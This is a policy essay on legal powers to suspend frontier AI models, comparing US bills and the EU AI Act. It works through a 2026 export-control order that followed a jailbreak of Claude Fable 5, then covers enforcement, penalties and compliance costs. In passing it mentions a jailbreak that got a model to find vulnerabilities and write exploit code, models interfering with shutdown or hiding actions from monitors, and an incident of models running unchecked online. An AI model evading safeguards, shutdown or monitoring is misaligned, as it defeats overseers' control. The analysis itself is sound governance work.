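A developer can restrict or shut down a hosted model because, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the weights stay on the developer's servers when people use the model over the internet. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot switch it off.

In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies and links, but the files kept circulating. A government could do somewhat better by ordering large hosting sites and cloud companies to remove a model, which would stop casual users. But a determined attacker would use copies on private disks or in uncooperative countries, which the order could not reach.

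An emergency order cannot recover an open-weight model once it has been published, so a decision to restrict the model is more useful before publication. A later order could still stop the developer from publishing further versions, and defenders would learn from it which attacks to prepare for.

### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act sets out the most detailed American procedure for stopping a model. The table applies the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives to an invented case where the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing and the Secretary of Commerce takes nearly all the time allowed.

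| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | An IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| March 4 | Last day for the IVO to refer the matter to the Secretary (72 hours) |
| March 5 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| March 8 | Last day to send the order to four congressional committees |
| March 15 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
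| April 14 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and rule |
| April 18 | The Secretary issues a final order with a written finding |
| April 19 | The provisional order would have lapsed (45 days) |
| July 17 | The final order lapses (90 days) unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding |

The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to act on a referral. The Secretary can also act without a referral, which matters because only very large developers need an IVO.

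A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination, but the Secretary must first give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. In that case, the Secretary must explain why in writing and promptly offer the chance to fix the problem after issuing the order. A final order requires a written finding that states the facts and main reasons behind it. If the Secretary has published relevant test methods, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them.

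The threshold is lower than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or huge property damage. The disaster could therefore apparently be years away, as long as the risk of it exists now.

An order can stop training or internal use as well as public access, and it automatically extends to fine-tuned versions of the model. The Secretary could ban a model's use only for cybersecurity work, or only until the developer adds a specified safeguard. Every order must state the criteria for rescinding it, and the Secretary must rescind it once the developer meets them or the danger has passed. A developer can apply for rescission and must get an answer within 14 days.

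At the expedited hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define "adequate", and the Secretary can choose the hearing officer. A provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the ruling, whichever comes first, so a developer has good reason to request the hearing early.

The federal district court in Washington, D.C. would hear challenges to final orders, with appeals to the D.C. Circuit. The district court would have to set a schedule within 10 days, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Before a final order is issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims. A Secretary who let a provisional order lapse would apparently never have to defend its factual basis in court. The bill forbids a second provisional order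 on the same facts, but the first could last 45 days, which is a long time in this market.

### The Kill Switch Act and the European power

The AI Kill Switch Act focuses more on preparation. Within 90 days of enactment, Homeland Security would have to require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

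Covered incidents include those in which a model interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, conceals a capability or action from monitors, or is no longer under control. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. After determining that an incident has occurred and consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the department could order a proportionate response. It would then have to verify compliance through an audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

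The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department would have five days to answer, after which silence would count as refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, apparently without waiting for the department's answer. It could get to court much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. But a Kill Switch order would have no expiry date, and the department would not have to state what the company must do to get it lifted.

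A commentary in CyberScoop objects that the problem is hard to fix, partly because a switch that could stop a widely used model everywhere would attract hackers and foreign governments. The bill reduces this danger somewhat by leaving the controls with the company, so an official could order a shutdown but not carry it out. The rules should still require that two people authorize any full shutdown and that regular drills test whether it works.

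In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before making a request, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any resulting promises binding. Developers normally get at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is urgent. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with a request.

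The article requires a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk for the milder step of demanding that a developer reduce risk. Withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". The power applies to the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere. Whether it covers purely internal use depends on what counts as placing a model on the market, which is unsettled.

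### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a license before giving two of its models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreign employees at its American offices. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed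 available.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) countered that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new frontier models.

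On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disclosed that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement had not mentioned. But every other model that Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these tests are right, the withdrawal took little ability away from attackers. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders compare the two accounts. The report is hard to dismiss as a rival's attack because Amazon, which was involved, is a major investor in Anthropic.

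### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company privately, without a public rulemaking, that it needs an export license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to specific parties in China. A ban covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

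Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second rule can justify keeping a hacking tool from those services, but it is a weak reason to deny the model to civilians in a country like Canada.

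The harder legal problem is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if nobody transferred the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

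The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that a foreign laboratory could use a model's answers to a large number of questions to help train a copy, a process called distillation. But the regulations do not treat compiled software as source code merely because an expert might reconstruct the code from it, so the possibility of distillation probably does not make every answer an export. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory in which particular answers, such as working attack code, are controlled technology. He called the legal framework plausible on its face, but his narrower theory would support a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on the whole model.

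On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

### How access came back

On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. His letter did not address the requirement for Fable 5, so Anthropic apparently still could not let its foreign researchers use the model whose safeguards it needed to repair.

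The department lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days of lost access. According to The Decoder, Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organizations. Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company also promised designated agencies early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. DW reports that Reuters saw a letter in which Lutnick tied lifting the restrictions to Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and address them. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's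 "alignment" with US interests.

A licensing office might reasonably ask for some of these terms. But the filter addressed one reported flaw, while the promises cover future models and have no stated end. Anthropic had little room to bargain while its best model was off the market. Other developers also could not tell which terms they would have to accept to avoid a similar letter.

### What each law would have changed

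| | June 12 order | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce | Commerce | Homeland Security | The Commission |
| What officials must show | Risk that a foreign military intelligence service gets the model | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then 90 at a time | None | None |
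| Stated conditions for lifting the order | Not required | Required | Not required | Not specified |

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to connect the jailbreak to an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have been difficult if Anthropic's account of the facts was right, but possible if Sacks's was. The order would also have had to describe the danger and state how to end the restriction. Anthropic complained that the letter it received gave no specific details of the security concern. Lutnick could have suspended Fable until it had a better filter, without reference to anyone's nationality.

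The bill might not have restored access to Fable any sooner. Access returned after 19 days, and at that point a provisional order under the bill could still have been in force, with no court yet able to review the evidence for it.

The bill might also not have prevented another letter like Lutnick's. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but the June letter relied on the danger of foreign espionage. Anthropic could have argued that the jailbreak was a substantial part of the real reason, which would be enough to trigger the clause, but it would have had to prove this against the government's description. Congress could close this gap by applying the clause to any federal restriction based on a model's capabilities, whatever statute the official cites.

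The Kill Switch Act probably would not have permitted the June order. Nobody had reported damage on the required scale or a loss of control, and the jailbreak came from researchers' testing, which the bill excludes. But the bill has no exclusivity clause, so Commerce could still have used export controls. The requirement that developers be able to suspend accounts would not have helped either, because Anthropic did not know which accounts belonged to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to determine users' nationality. Such controls would make a future order narrower, but all users would lose some privacy.

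The European Commission could have opened a dialogue about the filter and made Anthropic's promises binding. It could also have requested that Anthropic withdraw the model, but only from the European market.

### Acting too late

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) says that OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days during the Hugging Face incident. Even if the Kill Switch Act had covered that incident, the 15-day reporting deadline would have been far too long. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit for an IVO referral would have allowed three of the four days to pass, and that period would have begun only when the IVO reached its conclusion.

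Officials can also wait too long to act when they have the information. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft throughout, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after most other countries had acted. An AI official would face the same temptation to wait if a model were popular and its developer promised a fix within weeks.

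When regulators learn of problems too slowly, the remedy is to require developers to report faster and to act without waiting for an order. Operators of American nuclear reactors must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, and they can shut a reactor down without waiting for its permission. An AI license could likewise require a report within hours when a model reaches outside systems without authorization. It could also name the employees who must stop the model and protect them from punishment for a false alarm. After the OpenAI incident, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Such rules could do more than a shutdown order because they would apply before anyone in government knew of a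 problem.

Reluctance to act is harder to legislate against, but conditions agreed when the model is licensed would help. If the license provides for automatic suspension when a universal jailbreak goes unfixed for more than two days, an official who wants to keep the model running has to sign an exception. But a rule written months earlier may not suit the actual emergency, so the official should be able to grant that exception quickly.

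### Political misuse

Officials who can remove a company's product overnight may be tempted to use that power to punish the company. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This led some observers to suspect retaliation.

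The evidence does not establish that the order was motivated by a grudge. Amazon's report was real, the government withdrew the order within three weeks, and the Center for American Progress, though critical of the president, concedes that another administration might have done the same. But without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether such a decision was made for security reasons or out of a grudge. The center also fears that officials could secretly dictate what a model may say as a condition of release, which would raise the constitutional problem of prior restraint.

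Anthropic itself has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent statutory process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted decisions to draw on third-party assessment and to be protected from political favoritism. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that would bring a model under export controls. Developers would then know the limit in advance, and officials would have to explain why they restricted one model above it but not another.

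The FRONTIER Act does much of this through written reasons, expiry dates and notice to Congress. But the Secretary, a political appointee, can overrule the Under Secretary for AI Security, whose office would have the technical staff. The bill also requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might not learn the official reasons for an order that lapsed after 45 days.

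Several improvements would not slow an emergency order. The Secretary could publish a redacted provisional order within a few days, along with any disagreement from the technical staff. A judge could review the evidence after a week or two while the order stayed in force. The Secretary could also be required to explain why comparable models remained available. In June, that would have meant answering Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

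## Detecting violations and setting penalties

A developer could break a licensing law by training a model without permission, using one internally without declaring it, or lying in a filing. Unlicensed training is hardest to find when the company has never dealt with the regulator, because no inspector visits it and no auditor reads its records. The evidence would have to come from whoever sells the company chips, computing time or electricity. If the developer is registered, its own staff, auditors and incident reports are better sources.

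### Chips, clouds and electricity

A training run of 10^26 operations needs a lot of hardware. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision typically used for training, but each chip in a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40% of that. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

| Length of the run | H100 chips needed | Power |
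|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 135 megawatts |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| One year | 7,900 | 11 megawatts |

A utility would notice a new customer drawing 135 megawatts, about as much as 110,000 American homes, but the electricity meter can't show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. A company could also spread a training run over a year so that its power use looked like an ordinary data center's. Newer chips need less power for the same work, so any power threshold would have to fall over time.

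A cloud provider knows each customer's name and can see how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and how much data moves between the chips. Thousands of chips working together at nearly full load for weeks suggest training, but the provider usually can't tell a language model from a weather model without access to the customer's code. No cloud provider can report a developer that trains models in its own data centers.

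In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train powerful models. A year later, before Commerce had finished the rule, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. A Senate bill from the previous Congress proposed both an AI Safety Review Office and oversight of chips and cloud computing. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act require no reports from cloud companies or chip sellers, so Commerce could easily miss a developer that never registered.

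Sales records show who first bought a chip, but not who has it after it is resold or smuggled. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those were all H100s in one place, they could complete the 30-day run. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in, partly from how long messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. The software could expose smuggling, but it would not show what the chip is computing.

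Spreading a training run over several sites makes each site less conspicuous. Ten sites could share the 90-day run, for example, using 4.5 megawatts each. Epoch AI concluded in *Could Decentralized Training Solve AI's Power Problem?* (2025) that a far larger run could be spread across about two dozen American sites without much extra time or money. A cloud provider could still detect such a run by adding up everything one customer rented, but a rule applied to each building separately would miss it. A customer that used several providers would escape detection unless the government combined their reports.

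Training over the ordinary internet is harder to trace, but in 2024 it was far below the frontier. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained across three continents that year, took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. But small, untracked runs will become a greater problem as algorithms improve.

### What insiders can reveal

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). Illinois and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours. All three shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

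The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. The National Law Review reports that in California and Illinois, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so the state laws would have required OpenAI to report it only if it qualified in another way, for instance because the model had deceived its developer and materially increased catastrophic risk.

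Incident reports also depend on the developer noticing and admitting the problem. The Kill Switch Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would require Homeland Security to consider whether a company voluntarily disclosed its violation when the department sets a fine, and would let the department subpoena witnesses and documents. The FRONTIER Act lists no such factors for its fines and gives the Under Secretary of Commerce no subpoena power, which is a serious weakness if a developer hides something.

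Employees may be the only people able to reveal undeclared internal use. California forbids retaliation against those who report safety risks, requires large developers to keep an anonymous internal channel, and lets successful whistleblowers recover their attorneys' fees. Illinois has similar protections and requires companies to tell employees about their rights. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone could report an incident confidentially, but the Under Secretary would not have to review reports from anyone except developers. The bill would not protect an employee who was fired for reporting. A separate federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has been in a House committee since May 2025 without a markup, according to Broadband Breakfast.

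Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade an employee whose shares are worth millions to report a violation. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. On a fine of $60 million, that would be $6 million to $18 million. A licensing office could offer similar rewards, though it would need staff to sort serious reports from opportunistic ones.

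Auditors are best placed to catch a false filing because they can compare it with chip purchases, electricity bills and training logs. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and lowered emissions during them. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. An AI auditor similarly needs records that the developer did not write for the regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could refer violations of the verification rules directly to the federal attorney general and those of participating states.

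The bill forbids knowingly false statements in the report that accompanies a new model, but that clause doesn't cover the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. General federal law probably covers those, since knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

### Moving abroad

| Source of evidence | Training spread over several sites | Training abroad |
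|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Weak when each site is small | Mostly satellite images, without utility records |
| Cloud providers | Good if someone adds up each customer's rentals | Mainly American companies' foreign data centers |
| Chip sales and location checks | Good if records cover every site | Weak after resale or smuggling |
| Employees | Good | Good if the law protects foreign staff |
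| Incident reports | Good if the developer is honest | Good if the developer is still covered |
| Audits | Good if the auditor can see every site | Depends on access |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would cover developers that operate in interstate or foreign commerce, wherever they train their models, so a company could not avoid the law just by moving its computers abroad. Illinois requires a filing to deploy or operate a model in the state, so training it elsewhere would not help a company that wants customers there. To avoid such rules, an American developer would have to give up its American business, which for most would cost far more than complying.

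A foreign subsidiary could be a more practical way to avoid the rules. The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity linked to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. The parent could argue that the subsidiary's spending does not count toward the thresholds, or that an emergency order against the parent does not automatically bind the subsidiary. A court might well reject that reading, but Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the Kill Switch Act's definition, which covers direct control.

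American officials have little power over a foreign laboratory with no American business. The Kill Switch Act would allow investigations abroad only where consistent with applicable law, so inspectors would probably need the host government's permission to enter a data center. The Sanders-Casar bill would use export controls and international agreements to prevent superintelligence from being built elsewhere, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Sanders argued that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require cooperation with China, in an Associated Press interview carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

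### Penalties on paper

| Law or bill | Main penalties | Who imposes or seeks them |
|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for not registering | Attorney general; DIGIT for registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same amounts | Attorney general; state agency for registration |
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
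| FRONTIER Act | $10,000 a day for not registering; up to $1 million a day for most other breaches; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, plus up to 10 years in prison if willful | US attorney general; participating state attorneys general, except for emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order | Homeland Security |
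| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company; forfeiture of assets | Courts |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, in the U.S. Congress text, instead sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day.

Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of a violation counts as a separate violation. A developer that broke three rules that carry $1 million penalties for 30 days could owe $90 million. A participating state attorney general could sue if the Justice Department did nothing, but a federal suit over the same violations would pause the state's case.

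The bill is less clear about the penalty for a developer that refuses to register. The registration clause sets a fine of $10,000 a day, but the general clause of the same section allows $1 million a day for any violation. Courts usually apply the more specific clause, so the lower figure is more likely. The general clause also lets the attorney general ask a court for an injunction to enforce anything in the section, including the ban on developing or operating a frontier model without a current filing. An injunction could stop the developer's work, which would matter far more than the fine.

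### When breaking the law pays

A company with a $65 billion annual run rate (its current revenue projected over a year) takes in about $178 million a day. If releasing a model without approval raises its revenue by 10%, and half of the increase is profit, it gains $8.9 million for each day of the violation. If the company cares only about money, the law deters it when the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds that gain.

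| Fine | Compared with revenue | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 a day | 0.006% of daily revenue | Cannot deter |
| $1 million a day | 0.6% | Cannot deter |
| $2 million a day | 1.1% | Cannot deter |
| $10 million a day | 5.6% | 89% |
| $20 million a day | 11% | 45% |
| EU maximum, one fine for a 60-day violation | 3% of annual revenue, or $1.95 billion | 27% |

The state fines are even smaller relative to such a company's revenue, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. A court may also impose less than these maximum fines.

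A public release without a license is almost certain to be detected, so a fine of $10 million a day would narrowly deter it in this example. Secret internal use is harder to detect. If the chance of being caught were 10%, the fine would have to exceed $89 million a day to deter a violation with the same gain. Better detection can therefore deter violations as effectively as a large increase in the fine, and it also helps the government stop them sooner.

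A fixed maximum is hardest on small companies. A start-up with $100 million in the bank could owe $60 million after 60 days at $1 million a day, while the large company would lose about eight hours' revenue. The European formula adjusts for size, and the €15 million figure applies to companies with annual turnover below €500 million. American criminal law can go further by allowing fines of up to twice the offender's gain. A civil fine of twice the gain would deter violations, however profitable, whenever the chance of being caught was above one half.

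### When a fine is not enough

An injunction that stopped all of the large company's sales for one day would cost it $178 million in revenue, about 18 times the FRONTIER Act's highest daily fine. If one model supplied half the company's revenue, suspending that model for 45 days would cost about $4 billion. Suspension is also a better remedy than a fine when a violation is still creating danger, or when the company is too poor to pay for the harm it might cause.

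The FRONTIER Act makes it fairly easy to get an injunction enforcing an emergency order. If the attorney general shows that a developer has violated the order or is about to, the court must order compliance without requiring the usual proof of irreparable harm. A company that ignored the court could also face sanctions for contempt.

Prison deters executives whose company could easily pay a fine. The FRONTIER Act reserves prison for people who willfully violate an emergency order or direct someone else to do so. The Sanders-Casar bill also covers certain decision-makers who act recklessly, according to Tom's Guide. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Such terms would make executives more careful, but they could also make staff afraid to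 report their own mistakes.

The same bill's "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve permanently. That penalty is hard to use against a company that many people depend on. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up auditing public companies after its 2002 conviction for obstructing justice in the Enron case, and most of its roughly 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Prosecutors have since been more reluctant to bring charges that could destroy a large company.

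Revoking an AI developer's only license could be so disruptive that officials might hesitate to do it. Threatening to suspend its permission to train new models would be more credible. Customers could keep using existing models, provided those were safe, while the developer lost ground to its competitors.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Little of this has been tried. Penalties under the New York and Illinois laws cannot begin before January 1, 2027, and the federal proposals are still bills. California's attorney general has been able to enforce SB 53 since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August, but neither appears to have announced a fine under these rules by early December. Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported in California, because the state's first anonymized summary is not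 due until January 1.

The best-known public accusation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February 2026, Fortune reported the group's claim that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

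## Working out what compliance costs and who pays

A licensed developer would pay the regulator's fee, compliance staff, evaluators, an outside assessor and security engineers. It would also lose money while it waited for decisions. Published figures for these costs are scarce, and most come from people who wanted the total to look small or large.

### Pricing each line

The fee is the easiest compliance cost to estimate. Based on the earlier figures for six developers, it would average $1.7 million per developer to fund New York's office and $10 million to fund one with 200 inspectors.

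The closest official US estimate of compliance staff time comes from a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or 333 hours each if it covered 15. Trade groups replied that this was far too low. Both sides had an incentive to skew the estimate, the agency downward and the trade groups upward. The only dollar estimate Rinehart cites, $570,000 to $815,500 a year, came from the chief executive of Pundi X, which is not a frontier developer but a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency.

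Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, also asked three chatbots to estimate the work. The highest estimate was 1,140 hours in the first year, or about $115,000 at $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California state estimate. But these figures cover only quarterly reports. Nobody has published a good estimate of the work involved in writing a safety case and answering an inspector's questions.

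The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) has the most detailed figures for evaluations. The Future Society, a nonprofit that was pressing for stricter rules, priced the toughest version of the AI Act then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it estimated:

- €644,000 for extra internal evaluation, by five people over a little more than five months
- €410,000 for external evaluation
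- €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system, based on the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of high-risk AI systems

The total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of what The Future Society thought such a model would cost to build. That percentage is probably too low, because the building cost includes the full price of the chips, which a company can use for several models. If the computing cost $100 million at cloud prices, as in the earlier examples, the same bill would be about 1.6% of that.

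The estimate for external evaluation also looks low by 2026 standards. Apollo Research, one of four evaluators at OpenAI, is sending six people there for four months, or two person-years of work. At $400,000 per person-year, including overheads, that would cost $800,000, nearly twice what The Future Society estimated.

No market price exists yet for an IVO's services. The closest comparison is the financial audit, which costs an S&P 500 company more than $10 million a year on average. That figure is reliable because companies must disclose audit fees to shareholders. However, financial auditors check accounts against long-established rules, while an IVO would have to judge a technology that its own developers do not fully understand.

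There is no good estimate of the cost of security. It depends on which thieves the regulator expects a developer to stop. Protection against a foreign intelligence service could require new buildings, different hardware and slower research. The cost also depends on how much of this the developer would have done anyway to protect its trade secrets.

### Two budgets

The first example is a laboratory with $20 billion in annual revenue, all from one model. The second is the newcomer from the section on coverage, which spends $1 billion a year and has almost no revenue. Each employee or assessor costs $400,000 a year.

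| Yearly cost | Laboratory | Newcomer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $12 million | $0 to $10 million | 0.06% of revenue; equal shares for the newcomer's upper figure |
| Compliance staff | $20 million | $4 million | Assumed: 50 people and 10 people |
| Evaluations | $10 million | $5 million | 30,000 trials at $168 each, done twice and once |
| Outside assessor | $8 million | $4 million | Assumed: 20 people and 10 people |
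| Security upgrades | $50 million | $15 million | A guess |
| Total before delay | $100 million | $28 million to $38 million | |

The laboratory would pay 0.5% of its revenue. If it passed the full cost on to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by 10 cents. The newcomer has no customers to charge, so its investors would have to provide about 3% to 4% more money each year. That would be a nuisance, but it would rarely deter anyone from investing in a company that already needs $1 billion a year.

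Security accounts for half of the laboratory's estimated compliance costs. If it cost five times as much as guessed, the total would rise to $300 million, or 1.5% of revenue. Any other item would have to be underestimated by a much larger factor to raise the total as much.

### What delay costs

If an order took the laboratory's model off the market for 45 days, the laboratory would lose about $2.5 billion in revenue ($20 billion × 45/365), or 25 times all the other costs for the year. Even a two-day order would exceed those costs. If a provisional and a final order under the FRONTIER Act ran their full length consecutively, the model would be off the market for 135 days and the laboratory would lose $7.4 billion in revenue.

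Most of this money would never be recovered. A company that postpones a large data-processing job may buy the same amount later, but individual users do not usually make up for the questions they could not ask. Some customers would also stay with a competitor. If 10% of customers stayed away for a year after service resumed, the laboratory would lose another $2 billion. However, it could use the idle chips for research or rent them out, so its profits would fall by less than its revenue.

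Waiting to launch a new model costs much less, since the old one stays on sale. Assume that the new model would bring in an extra $2 billion over a year, and that the regulator takes 60 days to approve it. If the model still gets its full year on the market, the developer receives that revenue 60 days late, which costs about $33 million at 10% annual interest. But if a better model replaces it on the date originally expected, the developer loses 60 days of the extra revenue, or about $329 million. Frontier models go out of date so quickly that the cost is probably nearer the higher figure.

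The newcomer loses money by spending without getting closer to a product. It spends $2.7 million a day, so a 60-day wait uses up $164 million, though some of that still pays for useful research. If the company has only six months of cash left, it may have to raise money before it knows whether it can sell anything, and investors would ask for terms much more favorable to themselves.

These are costs to the company, and the cost to the public can be smaller. When customers move to a competing model of similar quality, the competitor gains much of what the laboratory loses. The public loses more if the model was better than the alternatives or if hospitals and other businesses had built their systems around it. Because a suspension is not a yearly expense, a laboratory that expects one 45-day suspension every ten years should budget about $250 million a year for it, which is still two and a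 half times its other compliance costs combined.

A regulator that wants to keep compliance costs low should therefore focus most on making decisions quickly. Halving the fee would save the laboratory $6 million, while deciding on a launch ten days sooner could save it up to $55 million.

### Whether a license protects incumbents

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the best-known version of this objection in 2023, in Normal Tech's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Thousands of applications would then share the same security flaws, a job applicant whom one model rejected might be rejected everywhere, and those companies would decide what kinds of speech were acceptable. They also thought licensing was impossible to enforce,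 because training gets cheaper every year and malicious developers would ignore the law.

These two objections conflict, since a rule that nobody can enforce should not keep many competitors out. Both could be true if honest start-ups obeyed the rule and criminals did not, which would be the worst outcome. That is unlikely while frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips, but would become more likely if thresholds fell to a level that small groups could reach.

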